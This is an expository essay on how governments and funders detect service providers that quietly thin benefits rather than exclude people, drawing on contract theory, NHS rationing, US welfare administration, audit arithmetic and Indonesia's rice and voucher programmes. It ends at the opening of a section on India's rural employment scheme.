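# How principals detect agents who cut service quality instead of service coverage

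## Two ways to give people less

Governments, charities and firms often pay someone else to deliver a service. Economists call the party that delegates the task the *principal* (such as a ministry, funder or customer) and the party that carries it out the *agent*. The agent knows more than the principal about what it actually did, which gives it room to deliver less than it should. An agent that wants to spend less can serve fewer people or give each person less, and many people believe the second is easier to hide.

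In an invented programme, 10,000 people each have a right to 100 units of service a year, such as kilograms of rice or hours of a nurse's time. The agent must save 10 per cent of the total of one million units. It can strike off 1,000 people and keep giving the other 9,000 their 100 units, or it can keep everyone and give them 90 units each. Either way it delivers 900,000 units. It can also combine the two, for example by striking off 500 people and giving the remaining 9,500 just under 95 units each.

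Striking people off is a *coverage cut*, meaning that fewer people get the service because of narrower eligibility, refusals, removals or restricted access. Handing out 90 units is a *quality cut*, which leaves each recipient with a smaller benefit, less time or worse goods.

A principal that looks only at the total, or at the average per entitled person (90 in both cases), cannot tell the two apart. They differ in the headcount (9,000 against 10,000) and in the average per person served (100 against 90). A ministry that collects headcounts will therefore catch the strike-off but miss the thinner service. Interviewing recipients about what they got will reveal the thinner service but not the strike-off, because after a strike-off everyone interviewed has had the full 100 units. All of this assumes honest records, since an agent that keeps the 1,000 names on its books and marks them as served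 will pass the headcount too.

### What the principal sees

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard economic model of delegation, in which the agent picks an action that the principal cannot observe (*hidden action*). The principal sees only an outcome that depends partly on chance, so its monitoring is *imperfect*: the outcome is evidence of what the agent did, but not proof. Economists mostly use the model to design payments that give the agent a reason to make an effort, but it is also useful for studying how valuable such evidence is.

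In the survey's worked example, the agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort or make a full effort. Doing nothing always produces an outcome worth 0 to the principal. Moderate effort produces a 1 or a 7 with equal probability, and full effort produces a 7 with probability 5/6 and a 1 with probability 1/6. A principal that sees a 0 knows the agent did nothing, but a 1 can result from either moderate or full effort. If the principal thought those two equally likely beforehand, it should now put the odds at three to one in favour of moderate effort. If it then accuses the agent of holding back, there is a one-in-four chance that the agent made a full effort.

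Cutting people off is easier to detect than giving them less only if the principal observes the people who were cut off. Then it can clearly see that someone received nothing, while someone who received a bit less may only have had a bad week. This is roughly the intuition behind the common belief. But a principal that takes all its observations from the agent's list of recipients has no outcomes for the 1,000 people the agent struck off.

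### Announced and unannounced cuts

An *announced cut* is made through a published rule, rate or notice. An *unannounced cut* happens in practice while the published rule stays the same. Either can reduce quality or coverage, which gives four combinations.

An announced quality cut lowers the published benefit. The American welfare law of 1996 did this to food stamps, the federal grocery aid. David Super's 2004 law-review article *Offering an Invisible Hand* describes a low-income working household that would have received $224 a month in 2003 under the old law but could get only $200 under the new one. An announced coverage cut narrows the published rule about who qualifies. In 2015 *GP* magazine collected the policies of 145 of the local bodies that then bought care for England's National Health Service (NHS) and found that 62 per cent restricted some treatments based on whether the patient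 smoked, and 83 per cent based on body mass index. *Six ways in which NHS financial pressures can affect patient care*, a guide by the King's Fund, an English health-policy charity, cites these figures and adds that such restrictions are often in the patient's interest, since some treatments may work less well for overweight people.

The same guide gives an example of an unannounced quality cut. In England, the number of senior district nurses, who look after people in their homes, fell by 30 per cent between 2009 and 2014. Patients still had a district nursing service, but in a 2013 survey by the Royal College of Nursing, three-quarters of district and community nurses said they left necessary work undone for lack of time.

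American cash assistance after 1994 is the clearest case of an unannounced coverage cut. The share of eligible families that received it fell from 85 per cent to about half, and Super attributes very little of the fall in caseloads to tighter eligibility rules. The agencies did not cause all of the fall in caseloads, since some families stayed away out of pride and a strong economy had shrunk the number in need. But in the research he cites, at least 40 per cent of the eligible families outside the programme stayed away because something in the programme itself repelled them.

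The two announced cuts are equally visible, since anyone can compare $224 with $200 or read a list of who may not have an operation, but one may provoke more objection than the other. When American states wanted to save on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, some trimmed benefits because earlier extensions of eligibility had drawn so much publicity that withdrawing them was politically hard. Beneficiaries were still insured, as Super puts it, "just less so". A principal that reads its own programme's rules can see either kind of cut, however much attention the public pays. Unannounced cuts don't appear in the rules, so a family that a clerk wrongly turns away can be just as hard to find as a patient whose nurse skipped half the visit.

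### Six forms of health rationing

Most writing on hidden cuts in health care starts from a list by Rudolf Klein, a scholar of British health policy, who built on earlier work by Roy Parker. Maybin and Klein, in *Thinking about rationing*, distinguish six forms. A fuller wording, which *Rationing for medicines by health care providers in Indonesia* reprints with Klein's permission, supplies some of the detail here:

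- Denial: the service refuses to offer a treatment at all, because it works badly, costs too much, or both.
- Selection: providers choose the patients most likely to benefit, or raise the threshold for treatment.
- Delay: patients wait, so that demand comes down to what the service can supply.
- Deterrence: getting in is a nuisance. Receptionists are unhelpful, or there are no leaflets.
- Deflection: the provider sends the patient to another hospital, agency or programme.
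- Dilution: the service continues with fewer nurses on the ward, fewer tests and worse food.

The King's Fund counts the first five as restrictions on access, or coverage cuts in the terms used here, and only dilution as a loss of quality. Delay fits awkwardly among the coverage cuts because a patient who gets the operation a year late still gets it, but the service is worse.

Klein holds that dilution is the most pervasive and least visible of the six. Denial and delay make headlines, but a doctor who decides against an expensive test, or a manager who cuts a ward's staff to balance the budget, normally attracts no attention unless the result is a scandal. The King's Fund's *How are NHS financial pressures affecting patient care?* similarly notes that the media tend to cover delay and selection, and that dilution is "much more difficult to identify".

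One of its examples closely resembles the invented programme. Between 2011/12 and 2012/13, the number of people using mental health services in England rose by 5.1 per cent, while the number of contacts each person had with the service fell by 4.3 per cent. Total contacts rose by only about half a per cent, so the service was spreading almost the same amount of work over more people. Routine statistics showed this, but they could not show whether patients were worse off, because a team that reorganises itself well may also need fewer contacts per patient.

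Detecting dilution therefore requires both measuring what people get and knowing what they should get. The second requires a *reference standard* to compare the delivered service with, such as a legal entitlement or an earlier measurement. The invented programme has one (100 units), but the NHS mostly does not. It publishes no list of the services it guarantees, and patients have broad legal rights instead.

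Deterrence also makes Klein's ranking look less secure. The King's Fund calls deterrence particularly difficult to monitor, because it usually consists of things the health service fails to do. In 2014/15 only about a third of people newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes were offered a training course that national guidance recommends. Patients who never hear of the course don't know to complain, and the gap is known only because a national audit of diabetes care counted the offers. Delay, another way to cut coverage, can be easier to detect in some services than in others. The NHS tracked waits for hospital treatment against an 18-week target and published the results, but it did not routinely collect waiting times for physiotherapy or for most mental health care.

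### Formal and informal rationing

Super makes a similar point about welfare benefits, though almost entirely about coverage. Before anyone receives a benefit, they must apply for it, and the agency must find that they have followed the procedures and meet the substantive rules, such as those on income. *Formal rationing* changes these substantive rules. *Informal rationing* discourages people from applying or makes them more likely to get a form wrong or miss a deadline or an appointment.

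His arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. A worker is deciding whether to apply for food stamps worth $200 a month, or $2,400 over a year. Suppose the worker has a 40 per cent chance of being refused at the first application, a 30 per cent chance at each later review, and a 10 per cent chance of losing the benefit each time a change in income has to be reported. If reviews and reports both come every three months, the worker has less than a 14 per cent chance of still receiving food stamps at the end of the year, and the expected value of applying, after lost wages and travel, is about $693. If reviews come once a year and reports every six months, the chance is better than even and the expected value is more than $1,320. The two cases have the same monthly benefit and income limit, and differ only in how often the office requires reviews and reports. The percentages are assumptions,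 so the example is not evidence about any real office.

Outsiders miss this partly because the decisions are scattered. Local managers and individual clerks decide how much proof to demand and how promptly to answer the telephone, and no reporter can read all those decisions in one place. The procedures also look reasonable. When an agency demands a stack of payslips, most observers see an honest attempt to apply the income rule and forget the eligible people who will fail to produce them. A demanding procedure will certainly keep some eligible people out, but nobody can say in advance which ones. Almost any particular claimant could have got through with enough help, so someone who examines a single file may find no error in it.

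Super thinks that mixed devices can be even less transparent. If a state limits families to a fixed number of months on benefit and then reports that few families reach the limit, the public may conclude that the limit does little harm, when in fact many families have left early to save their remaining months. A quality cut can also show up as a fall in the number served. One way to drive people out of a programme is to make the benefit worse, for instance by restricting patients to bad doctors, until everyone who can manage without it leaves.

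Some of the legislators and senior officials in his account prefer informal rationing because voters will not notice it. This complicates the principal-agent picture, since these nominal principals make little effort to detect the rationing.

### Who might notice

Whether anyone detects an unannounced cut depends on who can see it and what else they know. In an *audit*, the principal or someone acting for it checks a sample of cases against a reference standard.

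| Observer | What they need to know to spot a quality cut | What they need to know to spot a coverage cut |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | What they should have received; neighbours are no guide if everyone gets 90 units | That other people who qualify get nothing, since their own service looks normal |
| Excluded people | What recipients get, which they rarely see | That the service exists and that they meet its rules |
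| Front-line staff | What the standard is, and how far short their own work falls | Which of the people they turn away are eligible; those who never apply are out of sight |
| Auditors | What a sample of recipients actually got, and the standard | Who was eligible, from a source other than the agent's list of recipients |

Someone who notices a cut must also tell someone who can act, and excluded people are badly placed to do this. American claimants can challenge a refusal at a hearing, but Super reports that very few ask for one and that the overwhelming majority of requests fail. Often the agency has followed its own rules. For example, if a claimant misses an interview because a bus broke down, and the rules don't provide for a second appointment, the hearing officer has nothing to correct. A principal that waits for complaints will therefore hear little about wrongful refusals. Front-line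 staff know more, as the nurses' survey suggests, but they work for the agent.

### Hidden, or only uncounted?

In the King's Fund's *Understanding NHS financial pressures*, a study of four services, problems with access and quality were both easier to detect in services that were measured. District nursing providers were tightening their criteria for access and rushing visits, and both changes were hard to detect because there was little national data on either. Hip replacements had extensive data, so outsiders could scrutinise both access and quality. Four services are a small sample, and much of the evidence on district nursing came from interviews, but the pattern does not fit a simple rule that cuts to quality are harder to see than cuts to coverage.

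A more recent example of measuring quality comes from English hospitals, which treat patients in corridors when they run out of space. This lowers the quality of care, but there was no national count of it until 2026. In March of that year, the NHS defined corridor care as at least 45 minutes in a clinically inappropriate area of an emergency department or ward (Pye, 2026, *NHS sets corridor care definition and orders trusts to publish data*). The first figures were published in June. More than 2,000 patients a day had received corridor care in May, according to The King's Fund (2026).

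The corridor care count is far from reliable. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's statement *Corridor care data welcome but accuracy and action are essential* notes that 30 hospital trusts reported no corridor care, incomplete data or nothing at all, and NHS England's *Corridor Care* (2026) cautions that trusts may not have applied the guidance consistently. The count also depends on a definition under which 45 minutes counts and 40 does not, and hospitals with something to hide still do much of the counting. Detecting cuts in coverage can require definitions too. A headcount of recipients needs none, so a sceptic could fairly see this as a difference between quality and coverage, but a headcount finds only the crudest coverage cuts. Finding a wrongful refusal requires defining who was eligible and what counts as turning them away.

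Quality cuts may be inherently harder to detect than coverage cuts, or they may be harder to detect only when nobody measures quality. If they are inherently harder, a principal that checks both with equal care should still spend more to detect quality cuts and miss more of them. If the difficulty comes from a lack of measurement, coverage cuts should be harder to detect wherever a principal weighs the rations carefully but never asks who went without.

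## How an agent chooses what to cut, and how large an audit must be

An agent that can save the same amount by thinning the service or by shedding people will compare what each cut is likely to cost it. Part of that cost is the penalty it expects: the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the penalty on detection, F, which might be a fine, a lost contract or a scandal. The rest is the agent's own cost of administering the cut, a. With Q for the quality cut and C for the coverage cut, the agent prefers the quality cut when

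p_Q·F_Q + a_Q < p_C·F_C + a_C

The saving cancels because it is the same on both sides. This is a special case of the rule Dütting and colleagues give for the hidden-action model, in which the agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus cost. It assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk, roughly knows the odds, and doesn't care which people lose out.

Suppose that either cut in the 10,000-person programme saves the agent $100,000. The other figures are invented too.

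| | Quality cut: 90 units each | Coverage cut: strike off 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 20% | 50% |
| Penalty on detection | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected penalty | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of administering the cut | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Total expected cost | $45,000 | $70,000 |

Cutting coverage costs more to administer here because someone has to write refusal letters and handle appeals, whereas staff can reduce rations just by using a smaller scoop. In a real agency, cutting coverage could easily cost less than cutting quality. For example, an office that stops answering the telephone reduces both its number of claimants and its staff costs.

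With these numbers, the agent gains $55,000 by thinning the ration. If the principal starts weighing rations and this raises the chance of detecting the quality cut above 32.5 per cent, the agent does better by striking people off, which still gains it $30,000. The weighing then changes who loses, but the programme delivers as little as before. To deter both cuts, the principal must raise both totals above $100,000. At the original chances of detection, that takes a penalty of more than $475,000 for the quality cut and more than $160,000 for the coverage cut.

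Even if agents mostly cut quality, it doesn't follow that quality cuts are hard to detect, because an agent's choice also depends on the penalty. The common belief that quality cuts are easier to hide concerns only p, the probability of detection. Suppose the principal detects 60 per cent of quality cuts, but the penalty is only $50,000 because nobody has lost the whole benefit and public anger is mild. The quality cut now costs the agent $35,000, and the agent still prefers it, even though it is easier to detect than a coverage cut.

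A principal can also shift the agent's choice by changing which outcomes it pays for, without monitoring more closely. In a worked example from the survey by Dütting and colleagues, moderate effort costs the agent 1 and full effort costs 2. If the principal pays 1 for the middling outcome and 3 for the best one, the agent nets 1 on average from moderate effort but only two-thirds from full effort, so it holds back. If the principal stops paying for the middling outcome, the agent nets a half on average either way, and the survey assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. Removing that payment makes moderate effort less attractive because moderate effort produces the middling outcome more often than full effort does.

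### Rewards for what the principal can measure

Payment can also make things worse when the principal can measure only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes the example of a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's care or helpful advice. The contract pays a fixed sum and may add a bonus for speed.

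The builder cares only about total hours and finds an hour of careful work no harder than an hour of hurrying. If the homeowner pays any bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed, because care earns nothing. The homeowner then gets a prompt job done without care, which is worth nothing in the model. With no bonus, the builder still works until work stops being pleasant, and is willing to divide those hours as the homeowner asks because the division doesn't affect the pay. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can measure speed perfectly.

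That result needs strong assumptions. Hours must be perfect substitutes for one another, the unmeasured task must be indispensable, and the agent must be willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. For an agent who is indifferent to risk and puts some effort into both tasks, it reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how the agent's costs rise with effort, and their ratio is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If a measured unit is worth 10, an unmeasured one is worth 8, and each measured unit displaces half an unmeasured one, the best bonus is 10 − (8 × ½) = 6. If the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach harder ones, the ratio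 is negative and the bonus should exceed 10.

A ministry that pays per person served and never weighs the ration is in the homeowner's position. But the formula separates measured work from unmeasured work, not quality from coverage. If the ministry pays for full rations and never checks who went without, the agent will look after its existing recipients and neglect everyone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom note a similar switch in factories, where piece rates may lead workers to abuse the machines instead if the employer can guarantee the quality of the output.

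One of their remedies is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first. A programme could do this by having one body enrol people and another deliver the service. Their evidence is suggestive at best for public services, because it comes largely from private firms. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure.

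### Quality cuts that nobody can prove

Sometimes the principal sees a quality cut but can't punish it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model a government that can run a prison itself or hire a contractor. The prison's manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, or into improving quality. The government and the manager both observe the results but can't prove them to a court, and the contract is too vague for either change to breach it.

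A contractor that runs a prison can cut costs without the government's consent and keep the whole saving. A public manager has to bargain for that consent and gets at most half of the saving minus the harm. Suppose that hiring cheaper guards would save $100,000, do $80,000 of harm to safety, and take $30,000 worth of effort to arrange. Society would be $10,000 worse off. The contractor would hire the cheaper guards anyway, because it would gain $70,000. The public manager would not, because the effort would be worth $30,000 and the manager's share at most $10,000.

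If the harm were only $20,000, hiring cheaper guards would leave society $50,000 better off. The contractor would do it, and so would a public manager who could claim half of the $80,000 net saving. A manager whom the government could easily replace would get less and might not do it. In the model, costs are always lower under the contractor. Quality can be higher or lower, because the contractor also has at least as strong a reason as a public manager to look for improvements, for which it can negotiate a higher price.

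Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides are stuck with each other, that they split the gains from bargaining evenly, that officials act in the public interest, and that the harm never exceeds the saving. Competition changes the result because a contractor that cuts quality loses money if users can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues consider that assumption plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care.

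In the choice inequality, p must therefore be the chance that the principal detects the cut and can prove it. If the principal sees that guards have been cut but can cite no contract clause against it, p is close to zero. The same vagueness can protect coverage cuts. Hart and colleagues mention the fear that private schools would find ways to reject children who are expensive to teach without violating the letter of their contracts.

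### When the agent cuts both at once

An agent whose recipients differ in cost may cut both quality and coverage, although the inequality treats the two cuts as alternatives. *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (Ellis 1998) models two health-care providers that compete for patients whose illnesses differ in severity. *Creaming* means giving low-cost patients more service than they should have, *skimping* means giving high-cost patients too little, and *dumping* means avoiding them altogether. In the terms used here, skimping is a quality cut and dumping is a coverage cut.

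What providers cut depends largely on how they are paid. If the payer reimburses whatever they spend, they give every patient too much care. If it pays *prospectively*, with a fee fixed in advance, they give mild cases extra services to attract them (*creaming*) and severe cases too little care (*skimping*). Suppose the fee is $1,000, and proper care costs $700 for a mild case and $1,600 for a severe one. A provider makes $300 on each mild patient, so it can profit by spending some of that on extras that draw them from a rival. It loses $600 on each severe patient unless it gives less care or finds a reason to send the patient elsewhere.

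Ellis finds that if providers dump severe patients, they also skimp on severe patients. This is probably because a provider dumps the patients on whom it would lose too much even after trimming their care, and keeps those just short of that point but gives them less care. A principal that discovers dumping therefore has a reason to examine the remaining severe patients, though a provider can also skimp without dumping anyone. Average care across all patients can hide the skimping. If half the patients are mild and get 110 units, and half are severe and get 90, the average is still 100.

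The result is theoretical and depends on the payment system and on what providers care about. In an earlier model, Ellis and McGuire (1986, *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*) found that fixed payments lead to too little service if doctors give too little weight to patients' benefit compared with the hospital's profit. A payer can reduce the problem by covering part of the actual cost, but then the provider has less reason to economise. Newhouse describes this as a trade-off between selection and efficiency, which depends on how much of the cost the provider bears. *Patient dumping, outlier payments, and optimal healthcare payment policy under asymmetric information* presents a model in which allowing dumping can be the best payment policy, because the payer gains information from it.

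### How many people an auditor has to check

A better measure of performance makes it cheaper to give an agent the right incentives. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) restates Holmström's 1979 principle that an additional signal reduces what the principal must pay to induce a hidden action if it contains new information about what the agent did. If the principal has already counted the roll, weighing the rations adds information that a second count would not. The audit is worthwhile only if the reduction in pay exceeds the cost of the audit.

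That cost depends largely on how many people the auditor must check. The sample sizes below are illustrations for the invented programme, calculated with textbook formulas.

Take the quality cut first. Each person should get 100 units, and the auditor averages what a random sample of recipients actually got. Individual amounts vary, with a standard deviation of 40 units, because some people miss a delivery and others collect for a neighbour. An average over n people has a standard error of 40/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the auditor raises the alarm if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from 100, so an agent that really delivers 100 on average faces a false alarm one time in twenty. For the test to catch a real shortfall 80 per cent of the time (its *power*), the shortfall has to be about 2.80 standard errors. This gives

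n = (2.80 × 40 / shortfall)²

Detecting a shortfall of 10 units takes a sample of about 126 recipients. Detecting a shortfall of 5 units takes about 502, because halving the shortfall quadruples the sample needed. If the auditor doesn't know what recipients are entitled to and must compare this year's recipients with last year's, both averages are uncertain and the number needed in each year's sample doubles, to about 251 for the 10-unit shortfall.

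The size of the programme has little effect on how many recipients the auditor must sample. About 126 would also be enough for a programme serving ten million people, and the auditor would still need about 78 in a village with 200 recipients. Quality audits therefore cost little per recipient for a large agent and much more for many small ones.

The strike-off is easier to find, as is commonly believed. If the agent has removed the names from the roll, a count reveals it with no sampling error. If the agent has kept all 1,000 names, the auditor can draw names at random and visit them. One in ten got nothing, so 29 visits give about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of meeting at least one such person, compared with 126 weighings for the quality cut.

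It stops holding when the people who lost out were never on a list. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 10 per cent of eligible people. An auditor who meets 29 eligible people again has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal, but first has to find them. If only 5 per cent of the population is eligible, that takes about 580 contacts.

Which audit costs more depends on the price of each contact and on how rare eligible people are. If a doorstep interview costs as much as weighing a ration, finding wrongful refusals costs more whenever fewer than about 23 per cent of the population is eligible (29 divided by 126). At 5 per cent eligibility, the quality audit is more expensive only if a weighing costs more than 4.6 times as much as an interview. The comparison is rough, because finding one refused person is much weaker evidence than a statistical test of an average.

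### What breaks the arithmetic

Honest agencies also make mistakes. If a well-run office wrongly refuses 5 per cent of eligible people, an auditor who meets 29 of them will find at least one wrongful refusal 77 per cent of the time, even though the office has made no deliberate cut. The auditor needs about 185 eligible people, and therefore about 3,700 contacts, to distinguish a 10 per cent wrongful refusal rate from the ordinary 5 per cent with the same test level and power as before.

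Ordinary losses also make the quality audit less reliable. Suppose sacks leak, and an honest agent delivers 96 units on average. An auditor who tests 126 recipients against the full 100 will wrongly accuse that agent about one time in five. If the auditor tests against 96 instead, he needs about 349 recipients to detect an agent that delivers 90. Someone must also have measured an honest programme beforehand for the auditor to know that 96 is normal.

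A missing reference standard is a more serious problem for an audit than a small sample, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. In *Supplier Discretion Over Provision*, Malcomson (2005) studies a purchaser that sees what a supplier provides but not the type of recipient, and applies the analysis to medical care. An auditor in that position can confirm that a patient received 90 minutes of nursing without knowing whether the patient needed 80 or 120.

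An auditor can use an earlier measurement in place of an entitlement only if the recipients haven't changed. Suppose half of the 10,000 people need 80 units, half need 120, and all get what they need. If the agent removes 1,000 of those who need 120, the average falls from 100 to about 97.8, although everyone who remains gets as much as before. An auditor looking only at the average would report a small quality cut and miss a large coverage cut. Ellis and McGuire (1996) developed a method for separating such effects and applied it to psychiatric patients in New Hampshire's Medicaid programme. They distinguished changes in the service given to the same patients from changes in the type of patient and in each hospital's share of the market. The method requires records over time that describe both the patients and the service.

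The formulas also assume that the auditor draws the sample at random. If the agent picks the 126 recipients, or learns their names in time, it can give each of them the missing 10 units, using 1,260 of the 100,000 units it saves.

Knowing the audit date in advance helps the agent almost as much. It can restore full service for the month of the audit and keep its savings from the other eleven. Surprise visits and records that the agent can't rewrite afterwards both prevent this.

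Agents also change what they do because they expect an audit, and the change sometimes lasts long after the audits have ended or become rarer. Shi (2021) studied audits of hospitals by Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for older people. The average audit rate for hospitals in 2011 was 2.2 per cent. An increase of one percentage point reduced a hospital's admissions by 2 per cent in the following years, even after Medicare had sharply scaled back the programme. Most of the lost admissions were stays of two days or less, which Medicare considered the most likely to be unnecessary. Hospitals' administrative costs rose for a time, partly because they bought software to check whether Medicare would accept a stay as necessary. However, these audits looked for too much service, and a hospital that expects to lose money on a doubtful admission has a reason to turn the patient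 away.

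## Rice rations in Indonesia and public-works wages in India

Indonesia's national rice programme was a large and long-lasting example of an unannounced quality cut. The government began supplying subsidised rice to poor households in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and later named the programme Raskin, short for "rice for the poor". Under its rules, an entitled household could buy 15 kilograms a month. The central government, as the principal, decided who was entitled, and its logistics agency took the rice to the villages, often in 50-kilogram sacks. Village officials, as the agents, then divided up the sacks.

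The officials sold rice to many households that weren't on the list and charged more than the official price. Entitled households received about a third of the intended subsidy.

A hypothetical example shows how the two practices combine. Suppose rice costs 8,000 rupiah a kilogram in the shops and 2,000 in the programme, so that a full ration of 15 kilograms carries a subsidy of 90,000 rupiah. A village with 40 entitled households receives 600 kilograms, but its officials sell 6 kilograms to each of 100 households at 3,000 rupiah a kilogram. Each entitled household then gets a subsidy of 6 × 5,000 = 30,000 rupiah, a third of what it should. Most of the loss comes from the sharing, but an auditor who weighed the rice without checking the price would overestimate the subsidy at 36,000 rupiah.

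The delivery record for this village would be correct, because twelve sacks left the warehouse and twelve arrived. It would not cover the sharing and overcharging, which happened when an official opened the sacks. A headcount would not reveal the problem either, because it would show 100 households served where the ministry expected 40. In real villages some rice also disappeared, but much of the rice went to neighbours, and most households got something.

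### Telling households what they are owed

Principals can detect short rations by telling recipients how much they should receive. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, tested this in 572 villages. In 378 villages chosen at random, the government mailed entitled households a card that identified them as beneficiaries and showed what they could buy. The other 194 villages continued as before. Some cards also stated the official price, and in some villages officials also displayed the list of entitled households in public.

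Entitled households received 26 per cent more subsidy in the card villages, and the effect was larger where the card showed the price or the list was on display. Other households received no less than before, so the gain came from rice or money that had previously reached nobody in the village.

A rise of 26 per cent on about a third of the subsidy still leaves the household with only about 42 per cent of it. The explanation that Banerjee and colleagues favour, bargaining between villagers and officials, suggests why the cards didn't do more. The economists give a simple version of the argument in a later study of the same programme, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2023), *Electronic Food Vouchers*. A household is entitled to a benefit b. The village head can threaten it with a penalty that would cost it X, for example by excluding it from village activities. Carrying out the threat would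 hurt the household and gain the head nothing, so both do better if he keeps part of the benefit and leaves the household alone. With equal bargaining power he keeps half of X, and the household gets

b − X/2

If the benefit is worth 100 and the household would lose 60 from the village head's penalty, it gets 70. Suppose a card makes the threat less credible and lowers this loss to 40. The household then gets 80, and it will keep getting less than 100 as long as the head has any threat left. Households also differ in how exposed they are to his threats, so they get different amounts.

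From 2014 the Indonesian government mailed cards to all of the rice programme's beneficiary households, more than 15 million of them. Five years later, in districts that still handed out rice, households that got any aid received close to the full amount in only 24 per cent of months. Many reported receiving between 20 and 50 per cent of it.

The cards also gave the ministry no information. Where they worked, it was through arguments in the village that no official in Jakarta heard. The cards made it harder for the agent to cut quality, but they did not make the principal more likely to detect it.

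### Debit cards instead of sacks

In 2017 the government began replacing the rice with an electronic voucher. The programme, by then called Rastra, was supposed to give each entitled household 10 kilograms of free rice a month. The household instead received a debit card in the name of a woman in the family, and each month a state-owned bank credited it with 110,000 rupiah, then about $8. The family could spend the money on rice or eggs at small private shops that the bank had signed up as agents.

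The government had 105 districts ready to convert in 2018 but not enough money to convert them all, so it chose 42 at random for that year and scheduled the other 63 for 2019. All but three of the 63 kept to the schedule. The 105 districts had 53 million inhabitants and about 3.4 million beneficiary households.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the results by working with the government to add questions about food aid to the regular national household survey, which covers about 300,000 households each March. The government then used national identification numbers to link the answers to the poverty scores it had calculated from a 2015 census of poorer households. These scores, which the government used to choose beneficiaries, predict a household's spending from things such as its assets and education. Because the survey didn't draw its sample from the village officials' distribution lists,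 the researchers could find people who should have received aid and got none.

The table compares rice and voucher districts in March 2019. "Poorer" households are those with scores in roughly the bottom 30 per cent, the group the programme was meant for. Each figure in the voucher column is the rice-district average plus the estimated effect of the switch, except in the last row, which gives what recipients reported.

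| | Rice districts | Voucher districts |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer households that received any aid | 67% | 56% |
| Average monthly aid per poorer household, counting those with none | 29,200 rupiah | 42,700 rupiah |
| Other households that received any aid | 29% | 15% |
| Average monthly aid per other household, counting those with none | 9,200 rupiah | 6,600 rupiah |
| Months in which recipients got within 10 per cent of the full amount | 24% | 92% |

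Under the vouchers, poorer households as a group received 46 per cent more than under the rice programme. Reduced rations almost disappeared, but the share of poorer households that received nothing rose from about 33 per cent to 44 per cent. The vouchers reversed both the rice programme's cuts in quality and its extension of coverage beyond the rules.

Not all of that increase was wrongful exclusion. Only about three-quarters of the poorer households had been officially eligible in 2017, and Banerjee and colleagues didn't have the ministry's final list, so some households that lost their rice had no right to it. Most of those left out weren't among the very poorest either. In the voucher districts, 13 per cent of the poorer households that received nothing were below the national poverty line, and another 15 per cent were just above it. But widows were less likely to receive aid under the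 vouchers than under the rice programme, and village officials who once gave rice to households missing from the list could no longer do so.

The same bargaining argument explains why the vouchers produced full rations when information alone had not. A village head who hands out rice already deals with every household, so bargaining takes no extra effort, but with vouchers he has to approach each household separately. Suppose he values that effort at 35. A household that he could threaten with a penalty of 60 would yield only 30, so he leaves it alone and it keeps all 100. One that he could threaten with a penalty of 80 would yield 40, so he approaches it and it ends up with 60. The model therefore predicts that a large group gets the full 100, no household gets between 65 and 100, and a few get much less. The voucher cards are also hard to divide among neighbours, and banking rules require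 the shop to check that the person using a card is its owner. The experiment tested the whole package at once, so it can't show which of these features mattered most.

The quality of the food improved too. The economists asked recipients to rate their rice on a three-point scale, which they converted to run from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.63 in the rice districts, and the switch to vouchers raised it by 0.20. People had long complained that the government's rice was discoloured, smelly or full of small stones. About two-thirds of the shops in the voucher programme bought all their rice on the private market. An electronic payment record would not have revealed this improvement, or a deterioration, because it shows only that a shop took 110,000 rupiah from a card, not what food the shop provided.

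A shop could also have reduced the ration by raising its prices. Rice prices did not rise detectably on average, but they rose by about 3.5 per cent in the quarter of villages farthest from their district capital. Even there, poorer households gained about twice as much in aid as they lost through higher prices.

Among households in the poorest 15 per cent, the share below the poverty line fell by about a fifth, from 21 per cent to just under 17 per cent. The estimated fall for the whole target group was smaller and could have been due to chance. The vouchers tightened control over what each recipient got, yet lowered the cost of administration. Delivering rice had cost about 4 per cent of the value of the benefits. The vouchers cost about 2 per cent if the programme pays the full rental of the shops' card readers, and 0.7 per cent if it pays only for those that shops would not otherwise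 have had.

However, the vouchers didn't reduce the amount that went missing. Households in the rice districts reported receiving about 59 per cent of the aid the government meant to give, and the share in the voucher districts was not detectably different. People may under-report aid in surveys, but that should affect both kinds of district. The extra aid for poorer households therefore came largely from their better-off neighbours' share, whereas in the card experiment it came from aid that would otherwise have gone missing.

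A ministry relying only on the bank's records would probably have concluded that the new programme was close to perfect, because nearly every card delivered its full amount and poor families without cards did not appear in the records. The survey revealed both the reduced rations and the families who had been left out, because interviewers asked all kinds of households what they had received and a separate source identified who was eligible. The extra questions were probably cheap, since the government was already running the survey, but the separate source depended on a census of more than 28 million households.

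### Wages on paper and in the hand

The evidence on informed recipients from India's rural employment guarantee is much less encouraging. A 2005 law entitled every rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year on public projects, mostly roads and irrigation. Local officials ran the projects, recorded who had worked, and paid most workers in cash. Higher levels of government reimbursed the officials based on these records.

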